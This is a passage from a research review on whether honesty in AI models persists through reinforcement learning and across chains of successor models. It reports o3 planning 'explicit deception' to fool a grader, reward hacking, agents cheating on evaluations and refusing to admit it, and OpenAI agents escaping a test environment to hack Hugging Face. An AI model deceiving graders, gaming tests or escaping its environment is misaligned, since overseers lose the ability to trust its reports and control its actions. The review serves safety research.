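The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. In one transcript, chosen by the researchers because it was striking, the late version recalls that OpenAI's leaders forbid deception, reasons that the grader will only run the unit tests, plans to make the promise and break it, and calls this plan "explicit deception". A promise that a model already intends to break is a lie about its intentions, so this behavior is much more closely related to honesty than most of the traits studied in this field.

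When o3 believed that the grader rewarded honesty, however, the late version broke its promise less often than the early one. Before the fine-tuning, the early version had broken its promise much more often than it did after either set of documents, so there is no sign that it started out honest. During training, o3's honest behaviour came to depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded. This may be worse for inheritance than a general decline in honesty, because a developer who tests the successor where honesty obviously counts would see an improvement.

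To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a chosen party and then tried to identify that party. The method mostly worked, but on three of the four tests a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. They also applied it to two models that others had trained to reward-hack. On a question of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 points for a reward-hacking version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the reward-hacking version and 2 for the original. Training a model to reward-hack seems to increase the grader's influence on its answers, though the size of the effect varies widely.

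The finding may not apply to every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find the effect when repeating the procedure on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect.

### Why variety might make it worse

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward. This would be an awkward side effect, because training on more kinds of task is a natural remedy for a model that learns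 tricks that work only on some tasks.

A hypothetical calculation shows why. Suppose that each update doubles the odds of any strategy that earned a reward, and that reward-seeking starts out 1,000 times rarer than a trick suited to one environment. After 20 updates in that environment, both have doubled 20 times, so reward-seeking is still 1,000 times rarer. Now spread the 20 updates over ten environments, each with its own trick. Every trick doubles only twice, whereas reward-seeking works everywhere and doubles 20 times. It ends up about 260 times as common as the trick in any one environment:

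(2²⁰ / 2²) / 1,000 ≈ 262

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, produced a similar trade-off. However rare reward-seeking was at the start, enough variety in training let it dominate by the end. On logarithmic scales, the boundary between cases where it dominated and cases where it didn't was roughly a straight line.

If graders in every environment reward honesty, then honesty also works across environments, and training would favour it for the same reason. This is an argument for including rewards such as OpenAI's confession score in every kind of task. But a reward-seeking model would be just as honest as a sincerely honest one wherever honesty earned a reward, and the two would differ only where nobody was grading, so training could not favour the sincere one.

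### Gemini before and after the later stages

The strongest evidence against erosion comes from the Google DeepMind study that found SFT accounts for most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour. The team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only Gemini's usual SFT, then compared them with the released versions. The released versions had also been through the later training stages, including reinforcement learning.

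The comparison covered four kinds of behaviour:

- In staged ethical dilemmas, judge models counted how often the model made the wrong choice and how often it recognised that it was in a test.
- Two sets of ordinary prompts measured unsafe answers to harmful requests and needless refusals of harmless ones.
- In a coding task, the model had to speed up a solution to an algorithmic problem, with a timing script that it couldn't edit, and a judge counted the runs in which it cheated.
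- On 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users, judges looked for a list of unwanted behaviours in the model's reasoning and answers. Many of the cases they flagged were probably false alarms.

The SFT-only and released versions scored very similarly throughout, which the team had not expected. If reinforcement learning generally wore away good behaviour, the released models should have done noticeably worse, especially on the coding task, where cheating would have helped. Kutasov and colleagues' improvements to Claude also survived reinforcement learning.

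DeepMind warns against applying the result to other model families and says it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. The tests also don't directly measure lying. Similar scores could also both be poor. If the SFT-only model already cheated on the coding task, the released model could cheat just as often without later training having made it less honest.

### How both results could be true

DeepMind counted how often a model misbehaves given its existing beliefs about its situation, while Højmark and colleagues changed those beliefs and measured how much behaviour changed. Two models can cheat equally often on a standard test and still respond very differently when they learn that grading no longer takes honesty into account. A Gemini model could therefore have become more reward-seeking without any change in its scores. Running the o3 procedure on Gemini before and after reinforcement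 learning would settle this, but nobody has published such a test.

The training also differed. The o3 versions came from a run aimed only at capability, whereas a released model has normally had some training for good behaviour along the way. DeepMind compared Gemini only at the start and end of the process. If capability training had made Gemini less honest and a later stage had reversed this, the comparison would have shown no change.

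A third possibility is that some effects of reinforcement learning were already in the SFT data. DeepMind's response-replacement experiments showed that Gemini's tendency to blackmail came from responses in that data. If earlier Gemini models wrote many of the responses after their own reinforcement learning, an SFT-only student could inherit the effects of that training, good or bad. The later stages would then add little to what the student had already inherited. DeepMind does not report whether this happened. A developer could test this by repeating the comparison with SFT responses written by people, or by models that had never been through reinforcement learning.

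The starting model probably matters too. The research group Geodesic emphasises "rich-get-richer dynamics" in a toy model of how initial conditions affect reinforcement learning. In the usual form of policy-gradient training, when two behaviours earn the same reward, the more common one gains faster. In the date example, true reports of success start out twice as common as false ones, so the false ones would fall below a third of such reports. But on a hard task where lies outnumber real solutions from the start, the lies would gain faster. Inherited honesty would therefore protect a successor well on tasks it can nearly do, but poorly on tasks far beyond it.

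These explanations are compatible, and the evidence doesn't single one out. It does count against the idea that capability training always destroys honesty, and equally against the idea that a model that starts honest will stay honest through any training. Honesty is most at risk when tasks are hard, the scoring ignores the model's report, and nothing keeps the model close to its earlier version. The drift penalty that worked for Cundy and Gleave would help with the last of these, but developers may hesitate to use it at full strength because it also limits the new abilities the training is meant to produce.

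### How much cheating remains

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The table gives the rates for eight of the 20 models. The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA, and the rest come from Gray Swan.

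| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models cheat the least, so cheating is not an unavoidable result of capability. But a model that rarely cheats in a test may still behave badly elsewhere. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Meinke argues that training had surely never rewarded breaking into Hugging Face, so the agents must have generalised from a broader pursuit of high scores.

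Only some of the conduct that Gray Swan's rates measure is dishonest. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The deletion was careless or worse, but only the missing report bears on honesty. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) provide more evidence about honesty. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated in AISI's cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked.

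These figures don't show whether a model inherited its honesty or lost it, because they don't include scores for the model before its reinforcement learning or for whichever model wrote its training data. Even within one company, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon have very different scores, and the gap could come from better tests in training, different data or a greater ability to recognise an evaluation. Recognising the evaluation could plausibly explain the lowest scores too, since Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less in peralice's test when the prompt mentioned a benchmark.

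## Does a trait survive many generations?

A successor that learns from one model may later help train another, so small gains and losses of honesty could add up over a long chain of models. Several groups have run such chains, some for ten generations or more. They measured traits such as fluency, sycophancy, a preference for owls and the refusal of harmful requests, but none measured honesty across generations. Their results are still relevant to honesty because they show when a trait fades, when it lasts and when a chain changes in ways nobody intended.

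### Model collapse

The first well-known result was about the loss of something more basic than a trait, the ability to predict text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. The models got worse at predicting the original articles, a decline the paper calls *model collapse*. Given a passage about medieval church towers to continue, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

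Rare content disappears first, because a finite sample can miss it altogether. Suppose that one response in 10,000 contains an unprompted admission of a mistake, and that each model trains on 10,000 of its predecessor's responses. The chance that none of them contains such an admission is

(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If models only reproduced the frequencies in their data, the admissions would then never return. Real models generalise from related examples, so the loss need not be that abrupt. Still, a chain of models could lose candour early if few prompts call for it.

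Models degraded much less across generations when some of the original data was kept. When Shumailov and colleagues included a random 10% of the original articles in every generation's training, performance fell only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on simple children's stories. Later models became steadily worse at predicting the original stories when each generation's stories replaced the previous dataset, but not when they were added to it.

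Gerstgrasser and colleagues also analysed a simplified mathematical case. With replacement, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. With accumulation, generation *i* adds an error proportional to only 1/*i*², because its data are a shrinking part of the total, and the sum has a limit:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

The error stays below about 1.64 times that of the first generation, no matter how many generations follow. Training on synthetic data alone is still dangerous, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable in that case.

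Keeping the first dataset protected the models trained on children's stories, even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those stories. Researchers usually describe this remedy as keeping human data, which is too narrow. A developer who wanted to preserve honesty might do better to keep the responses of a model known to be honest than to add more human writing, which contains a lot of bluffing and flattery. Neither study tested this, since both measured only how well models predict or generate data.

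### Traits that mostly hold or fade

A model can remain fluent while its character changes. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait grows stronger when models train on their predecessors' outputs. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing.) They studied seven traits: sycophancy, misalignment, misanthropy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, a mystical and gushing tone they call "bliss", and pessimism about the chipmaker NVIDIA's shares. Of these, sycophancy is the most closely related to honesty.

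To start a chain, Roe and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on a small set of responses that showed the trait. This seed model then answered open-ended questions about work, health and personal dilemmas. They trained a fresh copy of the original chat model on those answers, and that copy wrote the answers for the next cycle. Because each cycle in these reset chains began with a fresh copy, the trait could pass on only through the data.

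GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 100 for the trait and, separately, for coherence. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if the trait score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the seed model's.

With 250 or 1,000 responses per cycle, bliss stayed at about the same level for at least 20 cycles. With less data, the results were erratic. Superstitious optimism grew when the seed set had 24 examples and each cycle used 30 or 40 responses. With two more seed examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle.

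Chance could produce much of this. If the trait scores of individual responses have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average of 30 responses will typically be off by 25/√30 ≈ 4.6 points. If each model copied the average of its sample exactly, these errors would add up to about 14 points over ten cycles, close to the threshold for amplification. With 1,000 responses per cycle, they would add up to only 2.5 points.

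Roe and colleagues' repeat runs fit this explanation. They took cases in which a trait had grown, kept the seed model and the settings, and changed the random seed for the later cycles. Superstitious optimism grew in none of ten repeats, and sycophancy grew in five. When they also retrained the seed model, none of the repeats reproduced the original increase. The five repeats in which sycophancy grew are a reason for some caution, but Roe and colleagues had picked that case because sycophancy had grown in the original run.

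A second set of experiments used free-form documents instead of chat responses, to imitate model-written text entering pretraining data. These experiments tested only bliss, misalignment and pessimism about NVIDIA. The trait was amplified in 12 of 270 trials (about 4%). When a trait grew in either the chat or document experiments, the writing usually got worse. The most superstitiously optimistic model ended up producing little but lucky emojis, which a developer would almost certainly notice.

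The exception was continued preference training, which Roe and colleagues tested on four of the traits, but not on sycophancy. Each cycle started from the previous cycle's weights and used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to favour the latest model's responses over the original model's. Superstitious optimism and bliss grew under a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme. Coherence scores often stayed high, although sentences became very short.

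A model trained by imitation learns to match its teacher, so a perfect copy would show a trait only as strongly as the teacher does. This kind of preference training instead rewards whatever distinguishes the newest model from the original, so a model that already has the trait learns to show more of it. When Roe and colleagues restarted every cycle from the original model, the growth disappeared in all but one setting, where it stopped after the second cycle.

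Roe and colleagues consider sycophancy a natural candidate for this kind of growth, because users may keep preferring agreeable answers. They also name excessive hedging, which can be dishonest too if the model knows the answer. Ratings that consistently favoured candour might strengthen it in the same way, but the study didn't test that. It also used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait, so it is better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their size in a commercial model.

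### Ten generations of number lists

Roe and colleagues used training data that displayed the trait openly. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended the earlier single-step experiments on subliminal learning to a chain of models, using data that never mention the trait.

Vo and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen chat model with 7 billion parameters to choose owls whenever someone asked it for an animal. This teacher then continued 30,000 number sequences, and a filter kept only the replies containing nothing but digits and punctuation. A fresh copy of the Qwen model, without the owl fine-tuning, trained on those replies and then wrote the number sequences for the next generation. They ran three such chains for ten generations each. Only the first model in each chain trained on text about owls.

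Every model answered 20 prompts asking for a choice of animal, three times each. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The first students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth generation in 21.1%, while the original model never did in 300 answers. The transfer ratio relative to the first teacher was therefore about 0.56 after one step and 0.21 after ten.

The owl rate fell most in the first step, but that was also the only step in which the medium changed from text about owls to numbers. From the first generation to the fifth, each model lost an average of about 14% of its predecessor's owl rate, and from the fifth to the tenth about 7%.

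Vo and colleagues also measured the trait inside the models. For each teacher, they calculated the average difference between its activations and the original model's on a separate set of prompts about animals, then measured how far each student had moved in that direction. To avoid judging a chain by its own teacher, they used the direction from the other two chains' teachers. By this measure, the tenth generation still had about 57% of the teacher's value, compared with 21% of its owl mentions. The two figures can differ because a model names an owl only if "owl" scores higher than every other animal, so a student could move more than halfway towards its teacher and still usually name something else.

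From the first student onwards, the internal measure followed a power law closely. If *k* is the generation, it was proportional to

*k*⁻⁰·¹¹

Doubling the number of generations multiplies this by 2⁻⁰·¹¹ ≈ 0.93, a loss of about 7%. The percentage loss from generation 5 to 10 is therefore the same as from 50 to 100. With constant proportional loss, by contrast, every generation loses the same percentage, as in the earlier example where each model kept nine-tenths of its teacher's lead. The table compares the power law with a constant loss of 2.8% per generation, chosen to match it at generations 1 and 10.

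| Generation | Power law | Constant proportional loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 5 | 62% | 66% |
| 10 | 57% | 57% |
| 30 | 51% | 33% |
| 100 | 45% | 5% |

When Vo and colleagues fitted the power law to the first seven generations, it predicted the next three to within 0.2 percentage points. The rows for generations 30 and 100 are extrapolations, though, and the owl mentions themselves are too noisy to show which curve fits best. Ten generations also can't show whether the trait is slowly fading to nothing or levelling off above zero.

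If some parts of a trait copy almost perfectly and others copy badly, the fragile parts would tend to disappear in the first few generations while the durable ones remain, so the average loss per generation would fall. For example, an AI system's habit of reporting failed tests might outlast its willingness to contradict an expert. A single honesty score would not show which part had survived.

The three chains were also unusually favourable. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, and all eight mentioned owls in every answer. But the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, because some teachers wrote words when asked for numbers. Vo and colleagues had chosen one of the three seeds in advance and picked the other two for their high pass rates. In another chain, the teacher wrote mostly text, so few examples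 passed the filter and the trait did not reach the students. The decay figures therefore describe chains in which the first step had worked, and a randomly chosen teacher might pass on the trait much less effectively.

### Present but not expressed

All the students in these chains had trained under Qwen's default system prompt. When Vo and colleagues removed that prompt for testing, the tenth generation mentioned owls in none of 180 answers. A tester who saw only those answers would have concluded that the trait was gone.

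The internal measure still detected the owl preference on all 20 prompts, at 26% to 29% of the teacher's value. The measure was almost zero for a control chain whose first model had never learned to prefer owls. The missing prompt alone doesn't explain why the later models didn't mention owls, since the original teachers still mentioned them in 75% to 87% of answers without it.

Vo and colleagues checked whether what the students had learned could still produce the behaviour. They took the direction that separated a tenth-generation student from the original model and added it to the original model's activations. Without any system prompt, the original model now mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers, although the students never did. The equivalent direction from the control chain produced no mentions of owls. They had measured the students' direction with the default prompt, so the experiment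 doesn't prove that the same direction is active in a student that doesn't mention owls. But the result makes it hard to argue that the training had erased the trait.

A model's reasoning can also keep a change from showing in its answers. Jerry Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small Qwen reasoning model on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. The tests covered self-interest, acceptance of human oversight and compliance with harmful requests. As the harmful share rose, readings of the model's internal activity shifted steadily, but its answers didn't change noticeably until the share reached 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers shifted steadily too. The model's written reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers, so the model doesn't seem to have been concealing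 bad intentions. The study used one round of fine-tuning rather than a chain of successive models, and it didn't measure lying.

A model descended from a dishonest one could similarly pass an honesty test under one system prompt, or with reasoning on, and lie in other conditions. A successor could also inherit honesty without showing it in a particular test. Vo and colleagues did not try to extend a chain from a model that had stopped expressing its trait, so it is unknown whether such a model can still pass the trait on.

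### Drift from safe answers

In the chains described so far, someone deliberately put the trait into the first model. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) started with well-behaved models and found that training them on their own safe responses could make them unsafe (*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*).

In self-distillation, the same model acts as teacher and student. The teacher's prompt includes extra text, called a cue. The student, whose prompt lacks the cue, learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The updated model then takes both roles in the next round. Every update on a single response creates a new teacher, so this is continued training with a very large number of tiny generations.

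Abdel Sadek and colleagues used 20 harmful requests that the original models either refused or answered safely. One cue was the word "Excellent". They then tested the models on 440 others. When the teacher wrote the responses, compliance rose from 26% to 94% for Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3, both with 14 billion parameters. The cue "I like Owls" had a similar effect, raising Phi-4's compliance to 89%. When the student wrote the responses, the effect was smaller but still large. Scores on mathematics and instruction-following held up, so ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the problem.

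These figures come from the point in training at which the models scored worst on a validation set while still writing coherently. They show how far the drift can go, and a developer who stopped earlier might see much less of it. (With enough further training, the models began to write nonsense.)

As a control, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the cue "Do not help with my request". Compliance fell or stayed about the same, so repeated self-distillation alone did not cause the drift. More realistic feedback did. Qwen3's compliance rose from 31% to as much as 64% when a simulated user, instructed not to press for compliance, praised the model's refusals.

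In preliminary runs on randomly generated harmless prompts, the models did not become misaligned. Harmless prompts did cause the drift when Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected them for that effect. They estimated how much each prompt would move the model towards an already misaligned version, then trained on the highest-scoring prompts. Compliance rose to 83% for Qwen3 and 70% for Phi-4. An ordinary dataset is unlikely to match such a selection by accident, but reading the prompts would not reveal the danger. Mixing random harmless prompts with the harmful ones did not prevent the drift.

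Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly changes how the teacher begins its response, and that repetition amplifies the change. Suppose that the odds of a compliant opening are 1 to 1,000 and that the cue raises them by a tenth. The student learns the higher odds, becomes the teacher, and reads the cue again. After 73 rounds, the odds would be about even:

1.1⁷³ / 1,000 ≈ 1.05

The models did change most in the first few tokens of their responses, but the account is incomplete. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues added "Excellent" or "I like Owls" to the original models' prompts, compliance stayed the same or fell, so it isn't clear why training on the same cues should raise it. The effect also grew with size across six Qwen3 models. Compliance fell slightly in the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) and rose by 64 percentage points in the largest (32 billion). Larger models respond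 more strongly to their prompts, which may give repeated training more to amplify.

A model can comply with a harmful request without lying, so refusing is not the same as being honest. The method still matters for honesty because developers use it to instil good behaviour. For example, Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite work from 2021 that distilled a prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant into a model. Repeating that step many times might strengthen honesty, or it might change something the prompt didn't cover. A developer could not tell which had happened by checking that the prompt and the first responses looked harmless.

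### Revision and selection

One study of repeated self-improvement included truthfulness. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model revise its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles. After each cycle, the model received a new prompt with a rating of its answer and a list of the constraints it had broken. All 170 violations were on the 63 truthfulness tasks, and none were on programming or mathematics. The most common were fabrication (91) and overconfidence (48).

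This is weak evidence that honesty is the first thing to go. The cycles revised answers, and the paper describes no retraining, so they aren't generations of models. The constraints also differed between tasks. Code had to meet requirements such as valid syntax, which are easier to satisfy and check than a ban on fabrication. The average truthfulness score rose slightly, from 0.678 to 0.704. The paper also gives contradictory figures for the share of tasks that reached a stable answer, 27.5% and 91.5%. At most, the study suggests that repeated revision improves truthfulness less than it improves code or mathematics, where scores rose by 17% to 18%.

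In practice, people also select which outputs go into the next model's training data. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models this selection mathematically. A model's owner selects some of its outputs for training, the public then shares some of the new model's outputs, and those are used in later training. Each party is more likely to pick outputs it rates higher. Falahati and colleagues prove that if both parties rate some of the same outputs highest, the model ends up producing only those.

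Honesty gives this result an uncomfortable reading. Suppose that the owner rates all honest answers equally highly and the public rates all pleasant ones equally highly. Each party's selection doubles the odds of the answers it favours. In every round, an answer that is both honest and pleasant gains a factor of four, while an unwelcome truth and a pleasing falsehood each gain a factor of two. After ten rounds, the pleasant truths have gained on each of the others by a factor of

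(4 / 2)¹⁰ = 1,024

The falsehoods and the unwelcome truths have both almost disappeared. The resulting model would score well on a test that counts lies, yet it could mislead people by leaving out what they don't want to hear.

Falahati and colleagues conclude that if the owner and the public share no favourite outputs, the owner determines which outputs survive and the public only chooses among them. They also prove that when the parties' favourites differ, no process of this kind can preserve the favourites of both, give both equal influence and reach the same end point from every starting point, all at once. The theory assumes that preferences never change and that each model learns the selected data perfectly. Their experiment with language models offers no direct evidence about honesty, because the parties' preferences concerned only the number of words in a response.

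### What makes a trait fade, hold or drift

The training chains differ in where each generation starts and in whether anything besides imitation pushes the trait.

| Chain | Each generation starts from | Push besides imitation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues, SFT | The original model | None | Held with enough data, erratic with little |
| Vo and colleagues | The original model | None | Faded, more slowly over time |
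| Roe and colleagues, DPO with resets | The original model | Preference for the newest model's responses | Mostly held or faded |
| Roe and colleagues, continued DPO | The previous model | Preference for the newest model's responses | Grew |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | The previous model | A cue in the teacher's prompt | Refusal eroded |

Continued training can't cause the drift in the table without some other influence, because a model has nothing to learn from a teacher identical to itself. It does let the effects of small influences add up. The two DPO experiments are the best evidence for this, because they applied the same preference from different starting points.

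A simple formula captures the difference. Let *x* be a model's lead in honesty over the base model, *r* the share of that lead that the next model keeps, and *c* the push in each generation. Then

next *x* = *rx* + *c*

In a reset chain, *r* is usually below 1, and the lead settles at *c* / (1 − *r*). In continued training, *r* is close to 1, and the pushes accumulate without that limit. Suppose a base model is honest in 60% of pressured conversations and the first model is honest in 90%. Suppose also that each reset model keeps nine-tenths of the previous model's lead, that continued training keeps all of it, and that training for capability lowers honesty by half a percentage point per generation in both cases.

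| Generations after the first model | Reset chain | Continued training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 85% |
| 50 | 55% | 65% |
| 100 | 55% | 40% |

The reset chain loses most of its honesty early and then levels off. Continued training preserves honesty much better at first, but the loss never stops. If something also raised honesty, such as an honest predecessor that repairs some of the damage, the reset chain would instead level off above the base model's honesty.

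The amount of data affects both *r* and the random error around it. The traits Roe and colleagues studied held steady with hundreds of responses per cycle, and the trait Vo and colleagues studied did not carry over when too few examples got through the filter. Added context determines the direction in which a trait shifts, and the experiments with "Excellent" show that a developer can't always predict that direction by reading the context.

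Companies combine both kinds of chain. They may update a model several times by continued training, then pretrain a new one that inherits only through data, feedback and tests. A family of models could drift slowly between major versions and lose a larger share of its honesty whenever a new model is pretrained. The values of *r* and *c* for honesty are unknown, and finding them would require giving every model in a chain the same test of whether its statements match its beliefs.

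## Can an honest predecessor repair what copying loses?

A chain of models can lose honesty a little at a time, but developers can also restore some of it. An honest predecessor could help by telling them about the faults it knows of in itself and in the model it is helping to train. If they correct those faults, the next model should be at least as honest as its predecessor and report its own faults just as freely. Honesty could then survive imperfect copying, as long as the repairs kept up with the losses.

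### A ravine or a balance beam

The argument goes back to *Corrigibility* (2017), in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI corrigible if it helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. Most agents would prefer successors that share their own preferences, so an agent with slightly wrong preferences would pass the error on. A corrigible agent, however, prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences. It may know these only roughly, but it knows the overseer would want the rough version improved.

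Many imperfect starting points would therefore lead to the same good outcome, which Christiano calls a "broad basin of attraction". In a line of AIs that each design their successor, a small mistake would do little harm.

Honesty is only part of corrigibility, but it may be the easiest part to get. Christiano points out that an AI doesn't need an accurate model of people's preferences to predict that they don't want to be lied to. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Gillen (2025), the main recent critic of the basin argument, also considers a model that is merely truthful. It wouldn't search for its own flaws, and it might prefer not to help its developers at all, but it would tell them about any flaws it had noticed if they asked. The developers would have to think of the right questions and work out the fixes themselves.

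Later versions of the argument require more than honesty. Beren Millidge's *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025) argues that AIs which keep learning and improving themselves will need continual correction, however well they start. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AIs that take over alignment work must also be competent and wise enough to improve their successors. Its writers are fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but say it is unclear how it works or how easy it is to enter. They also mostly assume that the first AIs aren't scheming and behave the same in tests as elsewhere, though much of the problem of honesty is whether those assumptions hold.

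Christiano's essay also answers an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks an AI could seem corrigible while it is weaker than people, then behave in extreme ways once it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders that principle. Christiano expects corrigibility to be part of how an AI reasons rather than a separate principle it could reconsider. But he grants that learned corrigibility can fail in unfamiliar situations and isn't enough protection by itself.

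### When repair keeps up

Christiano says that his argument is "not at all formal". A small model, meant only as an illustration, shows what it depends on. Let *h* be the share of situations in which a model is honest and *r* the share of that honesty that copying keeps. The next model is then honest in *rh* of situations and has a fault in the other 1 − *rh*. Suppose that the predecessor honestly reports a share *h* of those faults, and that developers manage to fix a share *q* of the ones it reports. Then

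*h*′ = *rh* + *qh*(1 − *rh*)

Take *r* = 0.9, *q* = 0.5 and a predecessor that is honest 40% of the time. Copying leaves its successor honest in 36% of situations and faulty in 64%. The predecessor reports 40% of those faults and developers fix half of them, which adds about 13 points and brings the successor to 49%. Honesty keeps rising until repairs and losses balance, at

*h* = (*r* + *q* − 1) / (*rq*) = 0.4 / 0.45 ≈ 0.89

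Any starting value of *h* above zero leads there. When *h* is very small, each generation multiplies it by about *r* + *q*, so honesty dies out if *r* + *q* is below 1.

Repair may also need an honest grader, because developers often correct a model through training that another model scores. If the report and the grading are each honest with probability *h*, independently of each other, then

*h*′ = *rh* + *qh*²(1 − *rh*)

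With the same numbers, this version has a threshold near 0.26. Above it, honesty tends to about 0.85, and below it, honesty dies out.

| Honesty of the first model | After ten generations, honest report needed | After ten generations, honest report and grader needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85% | 16% |
| 40% | 88% | 56% |
| 90% | 89% | 85% |

The second version can also fail suddenly. Honesty has a stable level above zero only if *q* is at least 4*r*(1 − *r*), which is 0.36 here. At exactly 0.36, that level is still 56%, so a line of models could seem moderately honest for generations and then lose all of its honesty after repair weakens slightly.

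Nobody knows *r* or *q* for honesty. The lowest score on the MASK leaderboard, about 42%, is above the threshold, but *h* here means honesty about a model's own faults, and most of the models that AISI caught cheating wouldn't admit it when asked. However, the formulas are pessimistic in counting any honesty that isn't copied as lost, since a new base model may have some of its own.

The strength of repair, *q*, is the product of how often the predecessor notices a fault, how often somebody acts on its report, and how often the fix works. If each happens 80% of the time, *q* is 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. If each happens 70% of the time, *q* is about 0.34, and in the second version honesty eventually disappears, whatever its starting level.

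### Noticing one's own faults

An honest model can still be wrong about itself. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds mixed evidence on whether models have any access to their own workings that an outside observer lacks. In one experiment it describes, a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations predicted that behaviour better than a second model trained on records of it. In another, models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

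In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted the internal representation of a known concept into a model as it ran, then checked whether the model's reports about its own state changed accordingly. Lindsey concludes that models can sometimes report their own states accurately, though their apparent introspection is often an illusion. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that even this conclusion is too strong. It also re-examined tests in which models predict labels derived from their own internal activity, and found that the labels were often predictable from the input text alone. Without that shortcut, the models did little better than guessing.

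Repair doesn't require access to inner workings if a model can accurately describe how it tends to behave. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models of three sizes on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made them broadly harmful, and then retrained them on correct data. The models' ratings of their own harmfulness tracked their behaviour well, with a rank correlation of 0.79 across 15 models.

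The self-ratings were least reliable after the repair. In the trivia models, average harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, but self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The first measure counts only the worst of ten responses, so the size of each fall is more informative than the gap between the two measures. The two smaller models kept much of their harmful behaviour but rated themselves as largely harmless, so a developer who relied on the self-ratings would have stopped the repair too early.

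Some harmful models describe themselves as aligned from the beginning. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) trained six harmful versions of a Qwen chat model and asked each whether it was more like an aligned AI or a misaligned one. The three versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice picked the misaligned description in at least 96% of runs. The three trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice picked the aligned one every time, although the security-advice version responded harmfully at least once in ten tries on 97% of the test questions. When shown one of its own harmful responses beside an alternative, the insecure-code version identified its own only 14% of the time.

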